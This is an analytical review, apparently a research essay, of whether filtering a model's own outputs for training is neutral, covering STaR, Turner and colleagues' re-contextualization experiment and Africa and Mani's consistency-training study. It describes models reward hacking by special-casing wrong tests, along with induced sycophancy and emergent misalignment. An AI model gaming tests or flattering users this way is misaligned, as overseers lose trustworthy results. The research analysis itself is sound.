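When a model adds two numbers and writes out its working, a mistake in the working nearly always leads to a wrong sum, so checking the sum is a fairly good check of the working. Zelikman and colleagues warned that this is not true of multiple-choice questions, and collected cases in which GPT-J reasoned badly but still picked the right answer on CommonsenseQA. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have whatever property the question mentioned, asserted that one option had it, and concluded that that option was correct. At other times it made remarks on the topic that did not support the answer, or claimed that the question implied the answer without explaining why.

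The number of bad traces that pass depends on how often a guess is right. Let $s$ be the share of traces with sound reasoning, and assume that these always reach the right answer while all other traces guess and are right at rate $g$. The share of sound traces among those that pass is then

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

which is the selection formula with pass rates of 100% and $g$. If the model reasons soundly 30% of the time, a filter with a perfect answer key gives the following results.

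| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right | Sound traces among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Adding large numbers | about 0% | about 100% |
| Five options | 20% | 68% |
| True or false | 50% | 46% |

Filtering raises the share of sound reasoning in every row. On true-or-false questions, every answer in the filtered training set is correct, but more than half are still lucky guesses.

Drawing more samples makes this worse. Ten random guesses include at least one right answer 89% of the time on a five-option question and 99.9% of the time on a true-or-false question, so nearly every question the model cannot reason about adds a trace that reached the right answer by luck. STaR limits the problem by making only one attempt per question without a hint. Zelikman and colleagues also tried enlarging the training set by sampling more randomly instead of giving hints, and the resulting models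 were consistently worse than those trained with neither method. The damage was clearest on addition problems, where the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

That is surprising, because addition is the task where guessing should help least. Perhaps the model sometimes worked out the sum without relying on what it had written, so a right answer could still follow garbled working. The problem may also be worse in weak models. Singh and colleagues drew many samples per problem from the much stronger PaLM 2 models and still improved them. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning when guesses often succeed.

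### A filter that also checks the proof

One solution is to make the model's reasoning checkable. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes LogicGuide, a tool that connects a language model to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of premises. The model first translates the premises of a question into formal statements. To make a formal inference, it must then choose from the tool's list of every conclusion that follows in one step. Between these steps the model writes ordinary English, and it can still stop reasoning and guess.

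Poesia and colleagues used the tool in a self-training experiment with LLaMA 13B, an openly available model. The questions came from PrOntoQA, a collection of true-or-false puzzles with rules such as "Every wumpus is feisty" and some irrelevant rules that make the answer harder to guess from surface clues. The model attempted 200 puzzles, each needing one to five steps. The researchers ran two rounds of STaR with three training sets.

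Training on all unguided traces with the right answer produced no meaningful gain, while training on all guided traces with the right answer raised accuracy on new puzzles from 72% to 80% after one round. Keeping only traces whose answer the tool had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

The tool also changed how the model wrote its traces, so comparing unguided traces with guided ones does not isolate the effect of the filter. Comparing all guided traces with certified ones comes much closer, because the model and the tool were the same. The stricter filter removed traces in which the model made a few valid inferences and then guessed correctly. The model learned more without those traces, even though it probably had fewer examples.

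The formula above predicts some improvement even from unguided traces, since sound reasoning passes the filter more often than guessing. With 200 puzzles and two rounds, the gain may have been too small to detect. The lucky traces may also have harmed the model by teaching it to present a guess as the conclusion of an argument.

Without LogicGuide, the models that Poesia and colleagues tested usually made an unjustified guess and presented it as a logical conclusion. With LogicGuide, when no valid inferences remained, they wrote that the answer was unknown or impossible to conclude in 78% of cases, although no example in their prompts had shown this. On a true-or-false question, a filter that uses an answer key always rejects that honest response but accepts a blind guess half the time. Even an accurate key therefore selects for guessing over admitting ignorance, though the person who compiled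 it may never have thought about either.

A certificate covers only the inferences the model makes from its own translation of the premises, so flawed reasoning can still be certified if the translation is wrong. This rarely mattered in practice, since guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of their solutions. The greater limitation is that most problems in ordinary language are hard to translate into formal logic.

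Poesia and colleagues also expected fine-tuning to exploit weaknesses in the questions, so they left ProofWriter, a similar dataset, out of the experiment with LLaMA. ProofWriter has shortcuts that give away the answer without reasoning, and models quickly learn them during fine-tuning. This can happen even when every answer in the training set is correct, because checking answers against a key doesn't distinguish a
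 reliable shortcut from a proof.

In a last experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, which uses reasoning questions from law and business school entrance exams. The original model scored 52.5%. Training on ordinary correct solutions raised the score to 58.3%, and training on correct solutions written with LogicGuide raised it to 65%. So lucky guesses do not always cancel the benefit of training on correct answers, at least for a stronger model on longer puzzles that need three or more steps.

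Both trained models also used the terse style of the puzzle solutions on legal questions where it fitted. On one question about which court has jurisdiction, the original model wrote 132 words of reasoning, while a trained model wrote a single line. Nobody had filtered for brevity, so the style probably came from the format of the puzzle solutions. The change is harmless, but the claim of goal-neutrality rules out this kind of spread.

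### Training on honest code and getting more hacks

A defender of goal-neutrality can accept nearly all of this, because accuracy is a measure of skill. Lucky guesses are bad training data, and a model trained on them learns less. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, published by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner in August 2025, is harder for that defender to explain. They removed every hack they could find from a model's training data, and the model hacked more often after training on what remained.

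Their procedure, which they call re-contextualization, had four steps.

1. Give GPT-4o mini a set of coding problems along with their tests. One test for each problem is wrong, so a function can pass all of them only by special-casing that test.
2. Add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. This one tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case its solution, and warns that it will get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, GPT-4o mini hacked 28% of the time.
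3. Draw ten traces per problem and keep one at random from those that a judge model classifies as free of special-casing. This produced a training set of 146 traces.
4. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the kept traces, as though it had written them without encouragement to hack.

For comparison, they trained another copy on honest traces with the system prompt left in place. They then tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the encouraging prompt. They also repeated the training on sets that contained only hacks.

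| Training traces | Encouraging prompt kept in training | Encouraging prompt deleted before training |
|---|---|---|
| No hacks | Hacking became less common | Hacking became more common |
| Only hacks | Slightly more hacking than from honest traces without the prompt | The most hacking |

With the prompt in place, the model hacked less after training on its own honest solutions. When the experimenters deleted the prompt, the model hacked more, even though they used the same filter.

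The hacking probably came from the reasoning that accompanied the honest code. Selection among final answers cannot explain it, because the training set contained no hacks and a model that imitated it perfectly would never hack. The experimenters used a judge model to classify the kept traces and found that 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

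In one trace, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround in case one was needed, and then wrote a correct function. In another, it had to return the largest of three numbers and decided to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy a wrong test, but the code it then wrote returned the largest. Most traces were less suspicious. In a random sample of ten, the experimenters judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

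A hypothetical example shows how such traces could increase hacking. Suppose a model plans to satisfy the tests in 5% of its traces and special-cases in half of those, for a hack rate of 2.5%. After training, it makes such plans in 32% of traces, matching their share of the training set. Because the plans in the training set all ended in honest code, the model also acts on them less often, say one time in five. Its hack rate is then 6.4%. The rate rises because the plans become more than six times as common, which outweighs the drop in how often the model acts on them.

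This would also explain the results of training other OpenAI models on the traces from GPT-4o mini. After training without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked at high rates, hacked less. If a model plans to satisfy the tests in 80% of its traces and acts on half of those plans, it hacks 40% of the time, and the training just described would reduce that to 6.4% as well. However, all the models hacked more often after training without the prompt than after training with it.

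The prompt probably matters because it gives the model a reason to write about the tests. If the prompt stays in during training, such reasoning is already likely, so the model learns little except the honest ending. If the prompt is removed, training has to make the model more likely to think about the tests without being asked.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, thinks the result supports his view of what reward strengthens. Its implications for the claim about filters are mixed. The training was not neutral, since it changed a disposition that the filter was supposed to suppress. But the person who set the filter did not decide the direction of that change, and had less influence over it than the person who wrote the prompt, even though the prompt no longer appeared in the training data.

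A developer would not usually encourage hacking in a prompt and then remove that prompt before training, and the experimenters write that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Removing part of a prompt before training is less unusual in itself. STaR deletes the hints from its second attempts, and developers sometimes train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, so that they no longer need to include it. Other researchers have since changed prompts in the opposite direction to reduce hacking. More broadly, any training that makes a model reason more about reward hacking could lead to more of it, however well the filter detects hacks.

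### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

One reader of the post doubted that the labels were perfect, because a language model had judged which traces were hacks, and such judges make mistakes. The experimenters replied that with only 146 traces they could read many themselves. They also searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two finished functions and identifying the hack required no judge. One or two remaining hacks would probably not explain the result, because when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on a set in which about 1.2% of traces were hacks, hacking stayed close to zero until reinforcement learning began.

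The labels were also imperfect because the filter checked for special-casing but did not require the code to work. One of the ten randomly chosen traces contains a function that should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones. Given a zero followed by a one, which is already in order, it returns one swap instead of none. This bug is an honest mistake and doesn't weaken the finding about hacking, but it means the experiment tested a filter for honest attempts rather than correct results.

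Another objection is that filtering changes which problems remain in the training set. If the model nearly always hacks on some problems, removing hacks removes those problems too. The remaining problems would be ones where hacking is awkward, and the closest any trace comes to hacking on them might be to talk about the tests without special-casing. The filter would then favour that kind of talk. The experimenters replied that they had drawn ten traces per problem and kept one honest trace wherever they could, so problems with fairly high hack rates often stayed in the set. This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, because a problem with ten hacks out of ten would still have dropped out.

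The same reader predicted that removing traces that mention an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in the other models. The experimenters largely agreed, guessing that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o mini and by 70% in the other models. These forecasts show that even the experimenters expected much of the effect to come from reasoning that a stricter filter could find and reject.

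The most important missing control is training on the code without the written reasoning. If hacking still increased, the explanation above would be wrong. Two readers asked for this test, and one expected most of the increase to disappear. The experimenters agreed that it would be very informative, as would training with the reasoning rewritten. Without these controls, the evidence that the reasoning caused the increase is circumstantial.

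A rival explanation is subliminal learning, an effect researchers have found in which a model passes on a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it. The effect appears to be strongest when the same model writes the data and learns from it. GPT-4o mini may therefore have picked up its own prompted inclination to hack from patterns in the traces that no reader would notice. The experimenters ran the tests on other models to check this. In all of them, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it, so the experimenters concluded that subliminal learning did not fully explain the increase. They allow that it may have contributed in GPT-4o mini, where the increase was largest. One reader noted that subliminal learning may sometimes work between different models, which would make the check less decisive.

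Another objection concerns the comparison between training on honest traces without the prompt and training on hacks with it. A model that trains on hacks while the prompt asks for them may mainly learn to follow instructions. That would make it a weak example of a model trained to hack, so it would be less impressive that training on honest traces leads to nearly as much hacking. It is fairer to compare training on honest traces with and without the prompt, and the direction of the effect in that comparison is clear.

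One reader expected that with much more training on honest traces, hacking would fall below its original rate and perhaps approach zero. The mathematics of perfect imitation supports the same prediction. If so, the increase in hacking is limited to brief training, which is still the kind most developers do when they fine-tune. The experimenters caution that they confirmed the increase only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version. The result is small and has a plausible explanation, but the evidence that an accurate filter can fail is stronger than the evidence for why it fails.

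### Confidence after training on successes

In that experiment, the prompt encouraged hacking and the tasks contained wrong tests. Self-training on ordinary mathematics problems with a correct answer key involves neither. If it also has side effects, they are harder to attribute to an unusual set-up.

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for one such side effect in a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. They argue that training only on successes should damage calibration, because a model that never sees failed attempts marked as failures can't learn to tell them from correct reasoning and becomes overconfident.

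To measure confidence, they show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. If the model gives probability $P(\text{yes})$ to one reply and $P(\text{no})$ to the other, its confidence is $P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$. They sort the $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

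Yeom and colleagues trained six small models for three rounds on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then tested the models on new MATH problems and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which they had not used in training. The table shows each model's results before and after STaR. On the calibration measure, a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

| Model | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Calibration error on MATH | Calibration error on GSM8K |
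|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.3 → 3.5 | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.841 → 0.840 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 7.6 → 7.4 | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.303 → 0.284 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 13.3 → 13.5 | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.329 → 0.338 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 41.4 → 38.2 | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.445 → 0.541 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 40.7 → 43.2 | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.364 → 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 45.9 → 49.5 | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.215 → 0.215 |

Yeom and colleagues write that standard self-training consistently harms calibration, but their results don't support such a general claim. On MATH, calibration error rose sharply in one model, rose slightly in two and fell slightly in three. The model with the sharp rise, Qwen3 4B, became much better calibrated on GSM8K. The Llama models' calibration barely changed, but neither did their accuracy, so STaR may have had little effect on them overall.

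The figures also cast doubt on the idea that the models became overconfident. Calibration error includes both underconfidence and overconfidence, and overconfidence can contribute no more than the share of answers that are wrong. Qwen3 1.7B had the largest increase in calibration error on GSM8K, reaching 0.541 after training, but it got only 21.5% of the problems wrong. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 0.326 of its final error, which is more than half and the opposite of what the argument predicts.

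Another measure is whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. STaR worsened results on this measure for two of the six models on MATH and all three Llama models on GSM8K, while all three Qwen models improved slightly or substantially on GSM8K. On a set of short Python problems, results worsened for both models that Yeom and colleagues tested. There is some evidence of harm, especially in code, but no consistent pattern.

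An accurate filter can still greatly change a model's other dispositions, as it did with Qwen3 4B. The answer key did not measure the model's confidence, yet the model's calibration error nearly tripled on one set of problems and fell by almost three quarters on another. The same filter had very different effects on different models and problems, so the choice of filter did not determine those effects.

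Yeom and colleagues' own method uses the same answer key but also trains the model on its failures. The model still trains on its correct solutions, and it is also trained to judge all its attempts, answering "yes" for correct ones and "no" for the others. This reduced calibration error on MATH from 0.273 to 0.137 for Qwen3 4B, with almost the same accuracy, and from 0.382 to 0.108 for the 3B Llama model. But it raised the error for Qwen3 1.7B from 0.124 to 0.297, so adding the failures did not reliably repair calibration either.

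## Experiments that separate the filter from the rest of self-training

When a model trains on its own successes, the filter is one of several things that could change it. The developer's choice of prompts, sampling method and number of training steps could also have an effect. To find out how much the filter contributes, an experimenter can remove it, keep the rest the same, and train the model on its unfiltered outputs.

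Training a model on its own outputs can change it even without a filter, because the training set can differ from the model's usual output. In theory, a model that perfectly imitates a fair sample of its own outputs stays the same, but developers rarely draw a fair sample. They often lower the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, it picks the first 64% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, and always at a temperature of zero.

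### Removing the filter and measuring skill

Most experiments of this kind measure accuracy, and their results differ on how much the filter helps. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, an openly available model, on its own traces from long, multi-step tasks. Training without rejection sampling lowered the model's average benchmark score to 0.205, while training with it gave a score of 0.421. Both training sets had 1,181 examples, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

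*Hint Tuning* (2026) found the opposite on competition mathematics. A model trained on all 1,000 traces, right and wrong, scored 50.0% on one contest and 53.3% on another. Training on only the 421 correct traces gave 43.3% and 33.3%, though the smaller size of that set may have lowered the scores. Filtering by the answer key also unintentionally removed a disproportionate number of long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

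*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer can improve a model more than training on correct solutions written by people. This may be because the model-written traces are closer to what the model would write itself.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) held the problems and the number of retained traces fixed and varied only the source of the correctness judgement, such as the model's own majority vote or the true answer. With every filter, the problems that the model learned to solve on the first attempt were ones it could already solve within several attempts. Only nine problems were informative, but the result fits the view that self-training makes existing skill more reliable. None of these comparisons shows what happened to the model's other dispositions.

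### Seven methods and four induced faults

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* did measure dispositions. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give consistent answers across samples, prompts or answer formats. They first fine-tuned models to have a known fault, creating what researchers call "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

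| Fault | How they induced it | How they tested for it | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples from Taylor and colleagues' dataset of low-stakes hacks | 24 tasks, such as choosing a grader or writing code | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of subtly risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging the responses | 18% |
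| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which only the positive ones mentioned ambiance | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer | Similar problems with a wrong answer from the user | 78% |

The faulty model then generated training data from new prompts using one of seven methods, and the experimenters trained it on that data and tested it again. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the five smaller models with five random seeds each and the two largest with one each.

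Only three of the seven methods filter the model's outputs.

| Method | What the training uses | Filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The one of three samples to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token | Yes |
| Diverse decoding | The one of three differently generated outputs that a separate ranking model prefers | Yes |
| Multi-view consistency | The model's answer, if a judge finds that it matches the model's answer in at least one of two other formats | Yes |
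| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | No |
| Self-rewarding | A single response, with the model's own score from 0 to 5 written in front | No |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | The model's output for a plain prompt, as a target for the same prompt with a misleading cue | No |
| Activation consistency training | The model's internal activations on the plain prompt, as a target for the prompt with the cue | No |

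None of the filters checks whether an answer is correct, so they are more like a reward model or a model's own judgement than an answer key. Self-rewarding methods often select the best of several responses, but this version kept every response regardless of its score.

### When the top score brings more misalignment

Africa and Mani's proposition concerns filters that draw several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. For a fixed prompt, let

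$$\eta(s) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected output is at least as likely to be misaligned as one drawn without selection, and drawing more candidates never lowers that risk. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, selection has the reverse effect.

The proof has two steps. If one score falls below some value $t$ with probability $F(t)$, then all $k$ independent scores fall below it with probability $F(t)^k$, which is no larger. The best of $k$ scores therefore tends to be higher than a single score. The selected output's chance of being misaligned is the average of $\eta$ over these higher scores:

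$$P(\text{selected output is misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$$

Suppose half of a model's outputs score high and half score low, and that 50% of the high-scoring outputs and 30% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned, so 40% of all outputs are misaligned. If the highest-scoring of three candidates is selected, it comes from the high-scoring half 87.5% of the time and is misaligned 47.5% of the time. Swapping the two misalignment rates lowers the 47.5% to 32.5%. With a pass-or-fail score, selection amplifies misalignment when misaligned outputs pass more often than the others.

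The selected rate is an average of $\eta$, so it lies between the lowest and highest points of the curve. A developer can therefore plot the curve before training to see how much selection could change the training set. The proposition does not cover what a real network learns from that set.

### How often each fault became less common

The changes varied so much in size between runs that Africa and Mani mainly report how often a fault became less common. The last two columns below regroup their counts by whether the method filters outputs.

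| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Three methods with a filter | Four methods without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 52% | 73% |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 56% | 83% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 44% | 54% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 26% | 23% |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their detailed counts, which the table uses, add up to 682. The stated total seems to leave out half of the runs with the last two methods.

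If consistency training were neutral, each fault should decrease in about half of the runs. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment decreased significantly more often than that, and sycophancy significantly less often, so the methods as a group were not neutral. The evidence against neutrality is weaker for the filters alone. They reduced reward hacking in barely more than half of their runs, whereas bias-augmented and activation consistency training reduced it in 39 of 40 runs.

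Those two methods also seem to have damaged the models. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models trained with them scored 26% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A badly damaged model may hack less because it is less capable overall.

The average changes also look small for the filters. The average rate moved by more than five percentage points in only one of the twelve combinations of three filters and four faults. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

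Self-training can evidently make a model more sycophantic without a filter. Sycophancy rose by an average of 7.8 points with self-refinement and 6.0 with self-rewarding, neither of which selects among outputs. Among the methods that filter, it rose by an average of 4.2 points each with self-confidence and multi-view consistency, and fell by an average of 1.7 with diverse decoding. Sycophancy fell in about a quarter of the runs with a filter and about a quarter of those without.

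### Training on outputs that nobody selected

As a control, Africa and Mani trained four of the models on one output per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, and kept every output. In another experiment with the same four models, they used Skywork-Reward-V2, an independently trained reward model, to choose among several candidate outputs. This experiment comes closest to the rejection sampling that developers use in practice.

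| Fault | Average change without selection (points) | Average change with the reward model (points) | Runs in which it fell, without selection | Runs in which it fell, with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −6.2 | 70% | 65% |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −0.5 | 80% | 75% |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +1.7 | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +1.5 | 30% | 10% |

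The averages with and without the filter differ by less than one point for the first three faults and by 2.2 points for sycophancy. Without the control, a reader could easily have credited the reward model with the fall in hacking.

Africa and Mani conclude that selection and scoring specifically drive the rise in sycophancy. The reward-model result supports this conclusion, since sycophancy fell in only two of twenty runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. But it fell in only six of the twenty control runs, which is not a large difference with so few runs. Sycophancy also did not necessarily rise in the other eighteen reward-model runs, because it may have stayed the same in some of them.

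Africa and Mani also paired runs with the same model and seed. Compared with unselected training, multi-view consistency raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more (p = 0.042) and self-confidence by 6.7 points more (p = 0.062). Neither result would be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They acknowledge that the comparison is also confounded, because the unselected control always took the most probable token while most of the other methods sampled more randomly. These experiments therefore don't establish that selection encourages sycophancy, though it may well do so.

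Another test varied the number of candidates per prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B with induced reward hacking. With one candidate there is no selection, and with more candidates there is more of it, so if selection caused the fall in hacking, adding candidates should have strengthened the effect.

| Method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
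| Self-confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

Using a single candidate, with no selection, reduced hacking the most for two of the methods and nearly the most for the third. This is evidence against selection as the main cause of the reduction, although the differences may be mostly noise. The starting hack rate was 22.78%, which matches 41 hacks in 180 responses, and nearly every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/41. If the figures come from these counts, they are changes relative to the starting 41 hacks, and the difference between one candidate and four for self-confidence is a single response.

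The scores provide better evidence. Africa and Mani sorted candidates into ten groups by score and measured what share of each group was misaligned. In most cases, the share varied by less than ten percentage points between groups. For diverse decoding with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, between 47% and 56% of the candidates in each group were reward hacks. By the proposition, no choice among such candidates could change the hack rate in the training set by more than nine points.

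In most of these experiments, scores and misalignment were barely related. The one clear exception was reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the top-scoring candidates hacked less than the lowest-scoring ones. Africa and Mani call this a case of selection-driven amplification, but by their proposition, selecting the top-scoring candidates should reduce hacking here, and hacking in that model did fall, by 14.9 points on average. So the proposition may work where scores and misalignment are related.

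### A shift in the whole training set

If the choice among candidates made so little difference, something else must have changed the models. Africa and Mani distinguish selection among several candidates for one prompt from a shift in the training outputs as a whole. Write $P(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's usual distribution of outputs for prompt $x$ and $Q(\cdot \mid x)$ for the distribution of outputs in the training set. They define the shift as

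$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Lowering the temperature, asking for a revision and writing a score in front of each response all produce a shift without any selection. A filter that passes half of all traces also produces one, with a $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ of $\log 2$ by the divergence formula for exact conditioning, so a large shift doesn't rule out the filter as its cause. Evidence that the filter isn't the cause has to come from the comparisons with unselected outputs and from the flat score curves.

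A further test replaced some of the training outputs with outputs from other models. When half came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the induced fault, reward hacking fell by 39.0%, compared with 19.5% when none were replaced. When half came from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it fell by only 2.4%, compared with 24.9% when none were replaced. Which model the outputs came from seems to have mattered more than how capable that model was. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures describe the same treatment, so the gap between them gives an idea of the noise.

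Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. In their experiments, sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases. The outputs of an 8B and a 70B model on the same prompts diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

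This could work without a filter. Suppose a model hacks in 76% of its responses to a prompt, using ten different tricks equally often, and gives the same honest response in the other 24%. Each trick then has a probability of 7.6%, so a procedure that favours the single most probable response picks the honest one. The same procedure would pick a sycophantic template if it appeared in 76% of responses.

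This is plausible, but the tenfold difference may come from the tasks rather than the faults. Sycophancy appeared in short arithmetic problems, where two models have little room to differ, while the hacking tasks included open-ended writing.

### Differences between starting models

Instruction tuning made a large difference to how much sycophancy changed. Across the five methods that train on generated outputs, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained on human feedback. Reward hacking fell by nearly the same amount in both versions, 16.0 and 14.9 points.

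The base model also accounts for nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy. The overall figure of 4.2 points is an average in which five smaller models have about equal weight, and a rise of 19.8 points in one of them accounts for about 4.0 of the 4.2. In the other four, sycophancy seldom fell and hardly changed on average.

An earlier study had found that bias-augmented and activation consistency training reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the models they used. Both methods teach a model to respond to a misleading prompt as it responds to a plain one, which helps only if it responds well to the plain one. Those models were already sycophantic on plain prompts, so the training reinforced their sycophancy.

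One of the main results reversed in larger models. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, although it had fallen in 58% of comparable runs with smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, and spurious correlation fell in nine. Larger models may carry out hacks more coherently, which would make the hacks harder to remove. However, the ten runs come from two models with one seed each, and Africa and Mani call these results exploratory.

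Consistency training also increased compliance with harmful requests, which was not among the four faults. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. The main text correctly describes higher scores as more harmful, but one passage in an appendix describes them as safer.

These experiments cover one round of training and faults that the experimenters induced. They are good evidence that training on a model's own outputs can change its dispositions, and the best evidence so far that people can credit or blame a filter for changes that would have happened without it.

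### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues make the best case that success-only training is nearly neutral. One method they tested, REINFORCE with rewards of one and zero, is equivalent to fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions, this method preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO did. At the same level of new skill, both caused less forgetting than the methods that used answers from outside the model.

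A smaller experiment suggests that the training data matters more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten digits and accepted any label with the same parity (odd or even) as the digit, so each digit had several correct labels. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. This agrees with Africa and Mani's emphasis on the training distribution, although the two papers measured different things.

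Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less than fine-tuning on outside examples did. The experimenters compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, and the similarity score was 0.94 for reinforcement learning and 0.56 for fine-tuning. They do not report this comparison for the success-only method.

None of these experiments measured goals. Shenfeld and colleagues tested for forgetting with six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following, programming and truthfulness. The truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA, comes closest to measuring a disposition, because it tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They tested the success-only method on only one task with one small model. They also argued theoretically that policy-gradient training approaches the model closest to the original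 among those that always succeed, but the proof needs conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy.

The method also drew fresh samples throughout training, whereas self-training often collects a large batch once and trains on it repeatedly. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested that more common arrangement. It compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct answers, which came either from the original model before training began or from a larger Llama model. All three methods used the same correctness check, so the filter cannot explain differences between them.

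The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and three target tasks, which were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. For a similar gain on the target task, fine-tuning on the original model's own correct answers lowered accuracy on other tasks clearly more than reinforcement learning did. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced this drop in accuracy, but the model failed to reach the same target score, even with more passes through the data. Drawing new samples at the start of every pass substantially reduced the drop.

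Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the other tasks because fine-tuning often erodes safety training. This makes their measure more informative about dispositions than one based on skills alone. But they average accuracy over all the other tasks, so changes in mathematics or general knowledge could hide a change in safety.

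## Filters used in real training pipelines

Researchers running a controlled experiment know which traces the filter kept and why. Developers of released models usually publish less, but several describe their filters in technical reports. These reports show what the developers select for, and some include enough numbers to work out how strong the selection could have been.

### DeepSeek-R1

Lambert calls the account of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B, he notes, were trained in much the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline with five stages.

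1. Train DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and a required format. The result is R1-Zero.
2. Draw several traces per prompt from R1-Zero, keep those that are correct and readable, have people and language models rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on the rewritten traces.
3. Train that model with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for sticking to one language.
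4. Draw several traces per prompt from the new model, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on them together with about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
5. Apply reinforcement learning again, with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

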